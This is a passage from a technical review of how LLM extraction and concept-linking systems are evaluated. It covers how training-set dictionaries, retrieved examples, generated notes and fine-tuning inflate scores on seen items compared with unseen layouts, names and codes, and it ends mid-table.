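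*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) uses synthetic Spanish invoices. An older classifier had a precision of 91.9% on layouts from its training data and 67.2% on a new one. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given three example invoices in its prompt, had a precision of 95.2% on three layouts chosen to look different from the examples. Gemini received the invoices as text, without the page image. The researchers don't give its score on layouts that match the examples, so the result shows strong performance on unfamiliar layouts but not how that compares with familiar ones.

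An LLM can cope with a new layout partly because most forms print a label next to each value. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) traces attention through the layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small multimodal LLM, and finds that it goes first to the label and then to the value beside it. This method works wherever the two are printed. However, attention patterns are only indirect evidence of how a model reaches its answer.

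Fine-tuning can bring the problem back. Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned another small multimodal LLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on about 3,000 synthetic bank cheques. Its F1 rose from 0.847 to 0.983 on test cheques made by the same program. On 400 Indian-style cheques from another source, the fine-tuned model's F1 was 0.593, and it gave the date of all 400 as 06/05/2024.

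Every training cheque was dated 2024, so the model could get the year right without reading it, by using a lookup table with a single entry. The researchers used different records and background images for the training and test cheques, but the same program produced both sets, so the ordinary test couldn't expose the fault.

The 39-point drop is not purely an effect of layout, since the Indian cheques also name other banks and put the day before the month. Patel and colleagues didn't test any model on these cheques without fine-tuning, which would have shown how much harder they are. Fine-tuning also doesn't always cause such a large drop, as SmolVLM2-2.2B, a model of similar size, fell only from 0.906 to 0.788.

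### Companies do receive the same forms again and again

An accounts department may get most of its invoices from a few dozen regular suppliers. For that department, the score on familiar layouts is relevant, and it is sensible for a model to memorise where each supplier prints the total.

DocILE offers some evidence of how common repeated layouts are. In a random sample of 100 unlabelled documents, the clustering program matched 72 to a layout in the annotated set, and 86% of those matches were correct. So at least about 62 of the documents shared a layout with the annotated set, and the number could be higher because nobody checked the other 28. These are archive documents, and some of the broadcasters' layouts occur up to 100,000 times, so the share among documents a company receives could be quite different.

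Training on familiar forms also brings a real gain. On the synthetic cheques, the fine-tuned Qwen got all four fields right 88.4% of the time, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. The biggest difference was in the date field, where the commercial models tended to return every date-like string on the cheque, while the fine-tuned model had learned which one to copy. A company that handles only this kind of cheque would be right to choose the fine-tuned model.

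The reply doesn't justify a single score that mixes familiar and unfamiliar layouts in unknown proportions. SROIE's original score is roughly what a company would get if three quarters of its receipts came from businesses in the training data. Few companies will have that proportion, and a company's own proportion changes whenever a supplier redesigns its invoice or a new supplier signs up. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting known and unseen layouts separately. It adds that once developers have adapted a system using an institution's samples, that institution's documents are no longer an untouched test of generalisation.

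A test set needs many different layouts to give reliable scores on unseen layouts, however many documents it has. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), which has no layout in both its training and test sets, has 1,100 test documents but only 11 test layouts. Government and immigration forms make up 26.5% of its training layouts and none of its test layouts.

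## Training answers supplied to an LLM through dictionaries and prompts

An LLM system can use a benchmark's training answers even if the LLM's weights are left unchanged, as they were in the tests of GPT-4o and Gemini on unfamiliar forms. Developers can store the answers in a dictionary that handles familiar mentions before the LLM is called, add labelled training sentences to the prompt, or have an LLM turn the training data into written notes. These stored answers are in files that people can read and edit, so researchers can measure what they contribute by removing them, but few published evaluations do this.

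### A dictionary in front of GPT-3.5

SympTEMIST is a benchmark of 1,000 Spanish case reports in which annotators marked symptoms and gave them SNOMED CT codes. Vassileva, Grazhdanski and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-based approach for symptom recognition and multilingual linking*, describe a system that receives the marked mentions and has to find the codes. They also tested it on 350 case reports that the benchmark's organisers had machine-translated into five other languages. KIRI, the dictionary that won the SNOMED CT challenge, had no LLM behind it, but this system uses one for the mentions its dictionary lacks:

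1. Convert the mention to lower case and look for an exact match in a dictionary. The dictionary combines names from UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies, with the mentions annotated in the training set. If there is a match, return its code and stop.
2. Otherwise, use a multilingual version of SapBERT to find the five most similar names in a Spanish list of 289,734.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the mention, the five candidates, the Spanish report and one worked example, and ask it to choose. If its answer isn't one of the five, return "no code".

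In a variant for the other languages, GPT-3.5 also translates the mention into Spanish before the search. These are the accuracies, in per cent, as each stage joins the system:

| | Dictionary alone | With SapBERT | With GPT-3.5 choosing | With GPT-3.5 translating and choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.6 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| Dutch | 54.9 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| French | 52.7 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
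| Italian | 52.3 | 69.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Portuguese | 50.3 | 70.5 | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| **Average** | **54.0** | **71.4** | **72.6** | **73.2** |

On average, the dictionary provides almost three quarters of the correct answers. SapBERT adds 17 points, and GPT-3.5 adds about two across both its uses. In Spanish, GPT-3.5 raises accuracy from 58.9% to 61.2%, above the best competition entry (60.7%).

The system's lower score on Spanish doesn't show that it handles Spanish worst. A program transferred the annotations from the Spanish reports to the translations, and Vassileva and colleagues note that the mentions it transferred successfully may be the easier ones to link.

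They conclude that the choice of dictionary affected the results more than anything else. Their Spanish test results, all without GPT-3.5, give this only partial support:

| Names in the Spanish list | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Organisers' list and training annotations | 58.8% |
| The same, plus UMLS synonyms | 58.9% |
| Organisers' list and training annotations, plus random misspellings for rare concepts | 56.5% |

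The best list scores 2.4 points higher than the worst, about as much as GPT-3.5 adds. Almost all of that difference comes from the misspellings lowering the score, since the UMLS synonyms added only 0.1 points. Every list contains the training annotations, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed.

Removing the exact-match step from the Spanish system lowered accuracy only from 58.9% to 58.6%, even though the dictionary accounted for a large share of the correct answers. This is probably because SapBERT searches a list containing the same names. If a mention is identical to an entry, that entry will nearly always be its closest match, so the system returns the same code without the exact-match step. To remove a dictionary's effect, researchers have to delete its entries from every list the system searches.

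### Accounting by route

In a system of this kind, every mention takes one of two routes, so the formula for seen and unseen items carries over, with c as the share of mentions that the table covers:

**overall accuracy = c × accuracy of the table + (1 − c) × accuracy of the LLM on the rest.**

The English results are detailed enough to fill in the formula. The dictionary alone gets 59.6% of all mentions right. About another 2% match an entry but have a different code in the test set, so c is about 62% and the table is right on about 97% of the mentions it covers. (One such error, from the Portuguese data, is "macrocitose", or enlarged red blood cells. SNOMED CT lists it both as a clinical finding and as an abnormality of cell shape, and only the context shows which is meant.)

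For the remaining 38% of mentions, SapBERT's five candidates included the right code about 52% of the time, and GPT-3.5 picked it in 76% of those cases. This route is therefore about 40% accurate (0.52 × 0.76). Together, the two routes give 0.616 × 96.8 + 0.384 × 39.5 = 74.8%, close to the published scores.

GPT-3.5's 40% score covers only the mentions that the dictionary lacked. These are probably harder, and in almost half of those cases the right code wasn't among its options. The score therefore doesn't represent its accuracy on all mentions. A fair evaluation also needs to measure its accuracy on the mentions in the dictionary, with the dictionary turned off.

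Suppose two companies test their systems on the same 1,000 mentions. Both systems use the same table, which covers 800 of the mentions, but they use different LLMs.

| Correct answers | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|
| Table, on its 800 mentions | 780 | 780 |
| LLM, on the other 200 | 120 | 120 |
| **Whole system** | **900 (90%)** | **900 (90%)** |
| LLM, on the table's 800 with the table off | 480 | 760 |
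| **LLM alone, on all 1,000** | **600 (60%)** | **880 (88%)** |

Both systems score 90%, and both LLMs score 60% on the mentions they normally handle. Only the run with the table off shows how the systems differ. The first company's LLM scores 60% overall, so its system depends heavily on the table, while the second company's system would lose just two points without it. If both companies sell to a hospital whose notes contain few of the table's entries, the second system will probably do much better. Vassileva and colleagues did not run GPT-3.5 on the mentions the dictionary covers, so GPT-3.5 could resemble either LLM.

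It also helps to count the table's correct answers by source. A hospital using the table on its own documents can expect to keep the benefit of entries that UMLS also lists, but may lose much of the benefit of entries found only in the training annotations.

### Hybrids that report each stage

In *BELXTR*, Garda and Leser (September 2026) trained a search model on the benchmarks' labels and, in one experiment, had GPT-4o choose among its ten best candidates. The search model compares each piece of a mention with each piece of a concept's name, whereas BioSyn and SapBERT reduce the whole mention to a single vector. Garda and Leser used the refined test sets of Tutubalina and colleagues, which leave out mentions that occur in training, so the results show how much GPT-4o adds when exact repeats can't help. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

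| Refined test set | BELXTR alone | With GPT-4o choosing |
|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| BC5CDR diseases | 76.1 | 78.8 |
| BC5CDR chemicals | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| NLM-Chem (chemicals) | 70.2 | 80.2 |
| GNormPlus (genes) | 81.7 | 87.2 |
| NLM-Gene (genes) | 78.7 | 76.0 |
| S800 (species) | 85.9 | 81.7 |
| Linnaeus (species) | 59.6 | 70.2 |

GPT-4o adds 3.2 points on average but lowers accuracy on two of the eight sets. Garda and Leser attribute the loss on NLM-Gene to how little text GPT-4o was given. Many genes have the same name in several species, and the species is often named outside the sentence that mentions the gene. GPT-4o received only that sentence, while BELXTR received a longer passage. The loss is therefore weak evidence about how GPT-4o would perform with the whole abstract, and newer LLMs may well do better.

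On the full NCBI-Disease test set, BELXTR alone scores 88.8%. The drop to 73.9% on the refined set is ten times the gain from GPT-4o, so a paper that reported the hybrid only on the full set would mostly be reporting on familiar mentions. (The refined set also leaves out repeated mentions and those that need more than one concept, so exposure isn't the only difference.)

The LLM's contribution also depends on which step of the system uses it. Garda and Leser compare BELXTR with a system in which GPT-4o writes synonyms and definitions for a mention before BioSyn searches for it. On BC5CDR chemicals, this step raised BioSyn's accuracy from 82.0% to 94.0%. When GPT-4o then also chose among the candidates, accuracy fell to 92.7%. An overall comparison would show a gain of 10.7 points from adding an LLM but not the 1.3-point loss from the second step. The gain came from GPT-4o's knowledge of chemical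 names, learned in pretraining, which served as a terminology dictionary.

LLMs can also improve a lookup tool that has no training answers. In *Generalizable and scalable multistage biomedical concept normalization leveraging large language models*, Dobbins (2025) added an LLM to four standard tools for matching text to UMLS concepts. The LLM generated other wordings for each mention, which the tools also looked up. It then filtered out unsuitable concepts. On 5,523 mentions of diseases and conditions from MedMentions, F1 rose by 7.3 to 16.2 points with GPT-3.5 and by 12.2 to 21.7 points with Vicuna, a small open model.

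Dobbins used none of the MedMentions training labels, so a training-set dictionary can't explain these gains, although the public test data might have been in either LLM's pretraining data. The gains are much larger than GPT-3.5's two points on SympTEMIST, probably because the tools had more room to improve. The tools tend to return many wrong concepts, so an LLM can raise precision by rejecting some of them.

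### Training sentences retrieved into the prompt

An LLM can also receive training answers as worked examples. The prompt describes the task, shows some training sentences with their correct answers, and ends with the test sentence. Researchers call this in-context learning. A benchmark may have thousands of training sentences, so a retrieval program usually picks a few for each test sentence.

*Label-Guided In-Context Learning for Named Entity Recognition* (Bai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing training sentences to include in a prompt. KATE, a standard method from 2022, converts every sentence to a vector that represents its meaning and takes the training sentences closest to the test sentence, eight of them in the main experiments. The labels don't affect which sentences are chosen, but they appear with the sentences in the prompt.

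DEER, their own method, uses the labels for retrieval as well. It begins by counting how often each word in the training set occurs inside a marked name, within two words of one, or elsewhere. It then gives every word a weight. With the settings that worked well on most datasets, this is

**weight = share inside names + share near names + 0.01 × share elsewhere.**

For example, if "cancer" occurs inside a disease name 80% of the time, near one 10% of the time and elsewhere 10% of the time, its weight is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.901. If the shares for "the" are 1%, 15% and 84%, its weight is 0.168. Words absent from the training data get a weight of 1. DEER ranks training sentences higher if they share highly weighted words with the test sentence or have words of similar meaning, so a sentence about cancer ranks above one that merely has the same structure.

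After the LLM has answered, DEER uses the same counts to look for likely mistakes, and asks the LLM to reconsider three kinds of word:

- words that never occur in training, if their neighbours suggest that they belong to a name
- words that are nearly always part of a name in training, if the LLM left them out
- words at the edges of the names it found, if the counts suggest that the boundary is wrong.

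The follow-up prompts for the last two kinds include the training counts. In one published example, the prompt given to GPT-4o shows that "Italian" was part of a marked name in all 35 of its training occurrences. In another, GPT-4o has marked "Wenchang city" as a place. The follow-up prompt gives the counts for "city", which was never part of a name in training but occurred next to one 44 times and elsewhere 20 times. GPT-4o then shortens its answer to "Wenchang". Under the instructions, the LLM should follow the counts when the examples seem to conflict.

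These counts are a dictionary of single words drawn from the training set. When a system uses them, part of its score comes from stored statistics about the benchmark. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a system can't tell from a sentence about Wenchang whether the annotators counted "city" as part of the name. It can learn such conventions only from guidelines or labelled examples.

### GPT-4o on seen and unseen names

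GPT-4o has an F1 of 80.0 on NCBI-Disease with KATE and 84.8 with DEER, slightly above the 84.0 of a BERT model fine-tuned on the same data. Bai and colleagues also split the scores by whether the name occurs in the training set. They divide unseen names into new combinations of familiar words and names with at least one unfamiliar word.

| GPT-4o with KATE / DEER | Seen names | Unseen names, familiar words | Unseen names, unfamiliar word |
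|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 88.7 / 91.4 | 61.1 / 66.5 | 70.3 / 81.0 |
| BC2GM (genes) | 85.8 / 88.4 | 60.5 / 60.1 | 70.8 / 75.0 |
| CoNLL03 (news) | 95.5 / 95.7 | 84.9 / 87.7 | 91.2 / 92.1 |
| OntoNotes (mixed text) | 86.0 / 89.6 | 65.5 / 72.4 | 76.1 / 79.7 |
| TweetNER7 (tweets) | 71.1 / 74.9 | 45.9 / 46.9 | 58.3 / 58.3 |

With KATE on NCBI-Disease, GPT-4o scores 27.6 points higher on seen names than on new combinations of familiar words. The model may be copying labels from the examples in its prompt, but seen names may also be easier, as they were for SapBERT on CANTEMIST before it had trained on the benchmark's labels.

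The table contains evidence that difficulty matters. In all five datasets, GPT-4o does better on names containing an unfamiliar word than on new combinations of familiar words, even though the training set has less to copy for names with unfamiliar words. This is possibly because an unfamiliar word stands out as a name, while it is hard to tell where a new phrase made of ordinary words begins and ends.

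When Bai and colleagues let KATE choose examples from only 16 NCBI-Disease sentences, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 70.3. The F1 rose to 73.6 with 256 sentences and to 80.0 with the full set of about 5,400. Sixteen sentences can contain the answers to only a small share of the test mentions, so GPT-4o must get most of its score without copying them. Copying could explain the 9.7-point gain from using the full set, but a larger collection also provides examples that are more similar to the test sentence.

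DEER also improves on KATE for names that don't occur in training. On NCBI-Disease, it gains 2.7 points on seen names, 5.4 on new combinations of familiar words and 10.7 on names with an unfamiliar word. This is partly because DEER also counts the words near names, such as "risk of", which can introduce a disease that never occurs in training. When Bai and colleagues left those words out of the counts, the score on seen names hardly changed (90.4 instead of 90.6), but the scores on the two unseen groups fell by 4.3 and 6.3 points. On tweets, by contrast, most of DEER's gain is on seen names.

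The three groups in the breakdown exclude false positives, so the breakdown may leave out a drawback of DEER. On NCBI-Disease, DEER reduced the number of names that GPT-4o missed outright from 121 to 39, but raised the number of spurious names from 57 to 90.

### A zero-shot run as a control for difficulty

Researchers can separate the effect of copying from that of difficulty by running the same LLM on the same test sentences with no training examples in the prompt (a zero-shot run) and sorting the results into the same groups. The labels "seen" and "unseen" still refer to the training set, but the LLM has received nothing from it, so any difference between the groups must have a cause other than copying.

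Here is an invented result:

| | Seen names | Unseen names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 72 | 50 | 22 |
| Eight retrieved examples | 89 | 61 | 28 |
| **Gain from the examples** | **17** | **11** | **6** |

The gap between seen and unseen names was 22 points before the LLM received any training answers and 28 points after. These examples helped with both groups, presumably by showing what the annotators count as a name, but they helped six points more with seen names. Copying would explain only those six points, so it is a much less serious concern than if most of the gap had appeared after the examples were added.

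Bai and colleagues report no zero-shot run, so their results can't show how much of the 27.6 points on NCBI-Disease comes from copying. A zero-shot comparison has weaknesses too. An LLM that scores 95% on seen names without examples has little room to improve on them, so the extra gain from adding examples would look small. The zero-shot prompt also has to explain the output format and the types of name properly, or the comparison will partly measure misunderstood instructions. Contamination could also contribute to the gap without examples, so that gap may not reflect difficulty alone.

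The LLM reads only eight training sentences, so a name counted as "seen" because it occurs in the training set may appear in none of them. Dividing seen names into those that appear in the prompt and those that don't would be more informative. Researchers could also prevent the retrieval program from picking any sentence that contains a name from the test sentence. If the score on seen names then fell sharply while the rest of the prompt stayed about as relevant, copying would be the most likely reason.

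One of the published prompts shows why a prompt's contents matter. The test sentence is about football fans who were in Austria to watch a match against the club Rapid Vienna. One of the eight examples labels "Austria" as a place, so GPT-4o could have copied that answer. Three label "Vienna" as a place, but GPT-4o correctly returned "Rapid Vienna" as an organisation, so it evidently didn't copy that label. An evaluation that only recorded whether each name was in the training set would miss this.

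### Notes written automatically from training data

In newer systems, an LLM reads the training data and writes notes that accompany every later question. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present one such method, ACE, and call the notes a playbook. ACE uses LLMs in three roles. The first attempts a training question, the second compares the attempt with the correct answer and draws a lesson, and the third turns the lesson into a short entry. Ordinary code adds the entry to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles in the main experiments.

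The tests of ACE included FiNER, which requires a system to choose the right accounting tag from 139 options for amounts in company reports, and Formula, which requires financial calculations. ACE was run both with and without the correct training answers.

| Accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1 | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Playbook written without the correct answers | 71.1% | 83.0% |
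| Playbook written with the correct answers | 78.3% | 85.5% |

On FiNER, 7.2 of the 7.6 points gained depended on having the training answers, whereas most of the gain on Formula came without them. The extraction task evidently requires something that only the answers provide, which could be general rules for choosing between similar tags or a list of phrases with their tags. The sample playbook printed in the paper is for a different task, the use of apps by software agents, so it doesn't show which of these applies to FiNER.

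Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, print parts of what their system wrote for FiNER. In their two-level method, MCE, one LLM agent writes a "skill", a set of instructions for learning from the training data. A second agent follows the skill, studies the mistakes on the training questions, and writes notes as files. The first agent then revises the skill based on the results.

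The version of FiNER used to test MCE is much narrower than the original. It has 200 training questions and 100 test questions, and although the prompt lists all 139 tags, every correct answer is one of 12 tags for debt and credit. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 58% without notes, 71% with ACE and 75% with MCE. With 100 test questions, the margin of error on 75% is more than eight points, so the four-point lead over ACE is weak evidence that MCE is better. The 17-point gain over the model without notes is stronger evidence that MCE helps.

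The published excerpts contain both general rules and phrase-to-tag entries. Under one rule, the model must identify the kind of borrowing a sentence describes. The amount is the maximum borrowing capacity if the sentence describes revolving credit, which a company can draw on repeatedly, and the face value of the debt if it describes a term loan. A table next to this rule maps "$X revolving line of credit" to the tag for maximum capacity and "$X term loan facility" to the tag for face value. According to Ye and colleagues, the notes fill three files, one with rules for each tag, one with decision trees, and one with more than 30 specific error patterns and their corrections.

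The skill includes a warning against overly specific entries. According to the skill, the previous round had recorded 29 specific patterns and did 4.5% better on training questions than on validation questions, a sign of overfitting. Its example of a bad entry pairs a "Tranche A" loan of up to $16.0 million with the correct tag; the agent is supposed to write a rule about loan types instead. Yet the same loan appears later in the skill as a worked correction, and the final notes still include the file of specific patterns.

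Rules and entries aren't sharply distinct here. The mention in FiNER is usually a number, which is little help in looking up a tag, so the useful key is the phrase around it, just as position on the page can be the key for an invoice. An entry for "term loan facility" works for any amount and any company, so it generalises further than a stored name. But it still maps a fixed phrase to a fixed tag, and it will fail if a report describes the same kind of loan in other words.

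Other results suggest that the notes contain some of each. The best training accuracy was 95% for MCE and 94% for ACE, about 20 points above their test scores. The training and test questions come from the same narrow pool, so some of the notes' content probably helps only with the training questions, although the two sets of scores may come from different versions of the notes. However, MCE notes of about 1,500 tokens, roughly two pages, reached 73%, while notes of 20,000 tokens reached 75%. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require a long list of entries, but with only 12 correct tags, even two pages have room for several phrases per tag.

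The notes also work for much weaker models. Ye and colleagues gave the notes developed with DeepSeek-V3.1 to three other LLMs:

| Accuracy on the 12-tag test | No notes | With MCE's notes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17% | 65% |

Gemma's 65% is a real example similar to the hypothetical system that scores 90% using an LLM that scores 60% by itself. Without the notes, Gemma scores 17%, so the 65% alone could wrongly suggest that a model with 4 billion parameters has learned accounting tags fairly well. The notes may have helped partly by narrowing the choice, since the published excerpts cover only debt and credit and so steer the model away from most of the 139 tags.

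On another task, naming a disease from a patient's description of symptoms, MCE's output was close to an explicit lookup program. MCE produced 1,440 lines of code that search the description for keywords and decide which notes the LLM gets. For example, if a description mentions a runny nose, sneezing and a sore throat but no fever, the code passes on mainly the notes about allergy. At least 26 of the code's rules come from specific mistakes on training questions.

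Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested rules and entries separately on FiNER. This would be fairly easy because the notes are plain text. Researchers could delete the file of specific patterns and rerun the test, then do the same with the general rules. They could also sort the test sentences by whether they contain a phrase listed in the notes. If the gain appeared only in sentences with one, the notes would be working mainly as a dictionary.

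## Fine-tuning an LLM on codes: recall without transfer to new terms

Researchers can't delete an entry from a fine-tuned model's weights and rerun the test, as they can with a file of notes. In October 2025, Pericharla and colleagues instead compared a model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning. They tested only the last step of entity linking, in which a system already has a concept's standard name and must supply its identifier. Their questions contained no clinical text, so the results measure how well the model recalls codes, not how well it reads.

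### Two hundred pairs from each vocabulary

The researchers used the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), Gene Ontology terms for parts of the cell, and a list of protein names with their gene symbols. Typical pairs are ataxia and HP:0001251, nucleus and GO:0005634, and tumor protein p53 and TP53.

For each vocabulary, the researchers ranked the identifiers by how often they occur in PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical articles. They split the ranking into 20 equal groups and drew ten name-identifier pairs at random from each, for a total of 200 training pairs. They turned each pair into five differently worded questions and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these 1,000 prompts for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. They trained separate models to map names to identifiers and identifiers to names.

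The test covered the 200 training pairs and the unseen pairs, which numbered about 18,600 for the HPO, 1,639 for the Gene Ontology and 3,778 for genes. The unseen pairs were absent from fine-tuning, though many probably occurred in the pretraining text. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The table gives the percentage of pairs that went from wrong to right (gained) or from right to wrong (lost).

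| | Training pairs: gained | Training pairs: lost | Unseen pairs: gained | Unseen pairs: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO, name to code | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| HPO, code to name | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gene Ontology, name to code | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Gene Ontology, code to name | 33.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 24.0 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 48.0 | 3.5 | 13.9 | 6.0 |

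After fine-tuning, the Gene Ontology model gave the right code for 79.5% of its training terms, up from 2.5%. On unseen terms, its accuracy fell from 2.4% to 1.3%.

Only the gene models improved on unseen pairs. The paper's headline figure of 13.9% is for going from symbol to protein name, and it doesn't subtract the pairs that the model got right before fine-tuning and wrong afterwards. The net gain was 7.9 points, from 22.7% to 30.6%. A coding system needs the opposite direction, from name to symbol, where the net gain was 2.4 points, from 73.8% to 76.2%. Some of the improvement in protein names may also come from learning the source database's wording rather than facts about the proteins, because answers had to match exactly.

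### Where the pooled gain comes from

Pericharla and colleagues also report accuracy on training and unseen pairs combined. For Gene Ontology codes, it rises from 2.4% to 9.8%, which could pass for a modest improvement across the vocabulary. Converting the percentages to counts shows otherwise. (The counts for unseen terms could be off by one, because the published percentages are rounded.)

| Gene Ontology, name to code | Terms | Right before | Right after | Change |
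|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training terms | 200 | 5 | 159 | +154 |
| Unseen terms | 1,639 | 39 | 21 | −18 |
| **All** | **1,839** | **44 (2.4%)** | **180 (9.8%)** | **+136** |

The training terms account for the whole rise and more. They added 154 correct answers, and the unseen terms took 18 away.

The pooled result for gene symbols to protein names rose similarly, from 22.8% to 32.6%, but here about 300 of the roughly 390 additional correct answers were for unseen pairs.

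The pooled gain also depends on how many unseen terms the test includes. The 200 training terms make up 10.9% of the Gene Ontology test but only 1.1% of the HPO test, so memorising every HPO training code would have raised pooled HPO accuracy by only about one point.

The fine-tuning study's total of 1,839 Gene Ontology terms may be incomplete. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, from the same research group, counts 4,023 terms for parts of the cell. Curators had never used 54.4% of them to annotate a protein, which leaves about 1,835. The 1,839 terms may be roughly the ones in use, which would help explain why GPT-4o gave the right code for 35.6% of them but for only 17.8% of the 4,023. Spread over all 4,023 terms, 136 additional correct answers would be a gain of 3.4 points instead of 7.4.

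### Rare codes and arbitrary codes

Pericharla and colleagues propose two causes for these differences. How often an identifier occurs in published text affects how easily a model memorises it, and whether the identifier resembles its name affects whether training helps with other pairs.

The evidence on frequency comes from searches of PubMed Central. These are the average counts for the 200 training pairs in each vocabulary:

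| | Name | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| HPO | 23,452 | 1.1 |
| Gene Ontology | 7,452 | 17 |
| Genes | 1,863 | 1,857 |

HPO names are the most common of the three and HPO codes the rarest. Medical authors often write "ataxia" but hardly ever add HP:0001251, so an LLM's training text can discuss a sign at length without including its code. *Predicting Failures* found the same pattern in larger models. The LLMs gave the right code for 0.3% of the HPO terms and 0.4% of the Gene Ontology terms that curators had never used in an annotation.

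The frequency of a concept in clinical notes is a much poorer guide to invented codes. Born and colleagues estimated this frequency from 100,000 discharge summaries and found a correlation of only −0.04 with how often newer LLMs invented a SNOMED CT code. The phrases that most often received non-existent codes included common blood-test abbreviations such as MCV and RDW.

The training gain was 77 points for the Gene Ontology and 24 for gene symbols, although frequency might seem to predict the largest gain for gene symbols. The gain for symbols was smaller mostly because the model already gave the right symbol for 71% of the training proteins. It learned 83% of the gene symbols it had been getting wrong, compared with 79% of such Gene Ontology codes and 2.5% of such HPO codes, so gene symbols and Gene Ontology codes were about equally easy to memorise.

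Identifiers differ in how closely they resemble the terms they stand for. TP53 takes its letters and number from "tumor protein p53", while HP:0001251 has nothing in common with "ataxia". Pericharla and colleagues call identifiers like TP53 lexicalised, meaning that they behave like words, and those like HP:0001251 arbitrary.

They used the model before fine-tuning to convert each name and identifier to a vector, then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair to measure how similarly the model represented them. Higher values mean greater similarity. Protein names had an average similarity of 0.54 with their own gene symbols and 0.48 with other proteins' symbols. For the HPO and the Gene Ontology, a name was no closer to its own code than to any other.

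The difference for genes is statistically clear but small. Because the similarities of true pairs have a standard deviation of 0.10, many proteins must be no closer to their own symbol than to a typical wrong one. Shared spelling could also produce the difference without any shared meaning. The researchers didn't examine the fine-tuned models' vectors, so the result doesn't show that those models used the resemblance to answer.

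The two causes are also hard to separate, because gene symbols are both the most frequent identifiers and the most word-like. The causes may even be linked. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to Ids*, Do, Obafemi-Ajayi and Hier (2025) suggest that gene symbols came to function as words because they appear so often in the literature.

The journal version of the fine-tuning study, published in April 2026, has a better comparison. Pericharla and colleagues replaced the protein names with official gene names and paired them with both gene symbols and arbitrary numbers assigned by the naming committee. Training helped with unseen names mainly when the answer was a symbol, and it hardly improved the model's recall of the numbers. The names can't explain this difference because they were the same for both identifiers, but frequency still could, since authors probably write the symbols far more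 often than the numbers.

### Which codes the model learns first and which it loses

Some codes are partly stored before fine-tuning begins. A model's most likely answer may be wrong even though random sampling occasionally produces the right code. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) call this latent knowledge in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for each code 50 times and counted the code as latent if at least one answer was right. The test misses some weakly stored codes, since a code with a 1% chance of appearing in each answer would appear in only about 40% of sets of 50 answers.

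They then fine-tuned the model on 800 HPO terms and tested it after every epoch. It gave the right code for 2.8% of the terms before training and had learned 71.9% by epoch 20. A code counted as learned once the model got it right in any test, so accuracy at the end may have been lower.

| HPO training terms | Latent knowledge | No latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first correct answer | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
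| Fastest learning | 21.1% per epoch, at epoch 2 | 9.7% per epoch, at epoch 4 |
| Learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |

After adjusting for frequency, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi estimate that the model learned latent codes at about 2.7 times the rate of other codes. It also learned codes sooner for terms with many disease annotations. How often a term's name occurs in articles made no significant difference.

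The 71.9% is surprising because the result in the 2025 study was only 2.5% on HPO terms, with the same model, learning rate and number of epochs. The later study left out terms that curators had never used, about 40% of the HPO, but that can't be the main reason for the difference. Even if the model could learn none of those terms, the 2025 training set would still have contained about 120 others. Learning 71.9% of these would have given about 86 correct codes, but the model learned only five.

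The later study also had four times as many training terms, so the model's weights changed four times as often in each epoch. This may have mattered more, although neither study tested it. Rare codes seem to need more training, but the 2025 result doesn't show that they are hard to memorise in general.

To test for transfer, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 Gene Ontology terms and held out another 400. The model already gave the right code for 21 of the held-out terms. Of the other 379, only 22 (5.8%) ever became correct, half of them by epoch 3. Most of these were among the 40 or so terms for which the model had latent knowledge, and the remaining terms hardly improved. So when a fine-tuned model gives the right code for an unseen term, it has most likely recalled the code from pretraining.

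Fine-tuning also caused errors on codes the model had been getting right. Of the 43 Gene Ontology terms it coded correctly at the start, it got 24 wrong at least once during training. Terms in the training set were about 90% less likely to be lost at any given point, while latent knowledge offered no clear protection. With only 43 terms, these estimates are rough, but they agree with the 2025 study, in which the Gene Ontology model lost about 30 unseen codes and gained about 11. Developers who fine-tune a model on new codes should therefore include the old codes they want to keep. Adding an entry to an explicit dictionary, by contrast, leaves the other entries unchanged.

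### New names for codes in the training data

Training can transfer to a new name when the model has already learned the code. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on all 17,066 standard HPO names and their codes. They trained a second copy on the same data plus half of each concept's synonyms. After 100 epochs, both copies gave the right code for over 99% of the names they had been trained on, which again suggests that a model can memorise rare HPO codes with enough training.

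| Accuracy on new wording | Trained on names | Trained on names and half the synonyms | Word search |
|---|---|---|---|
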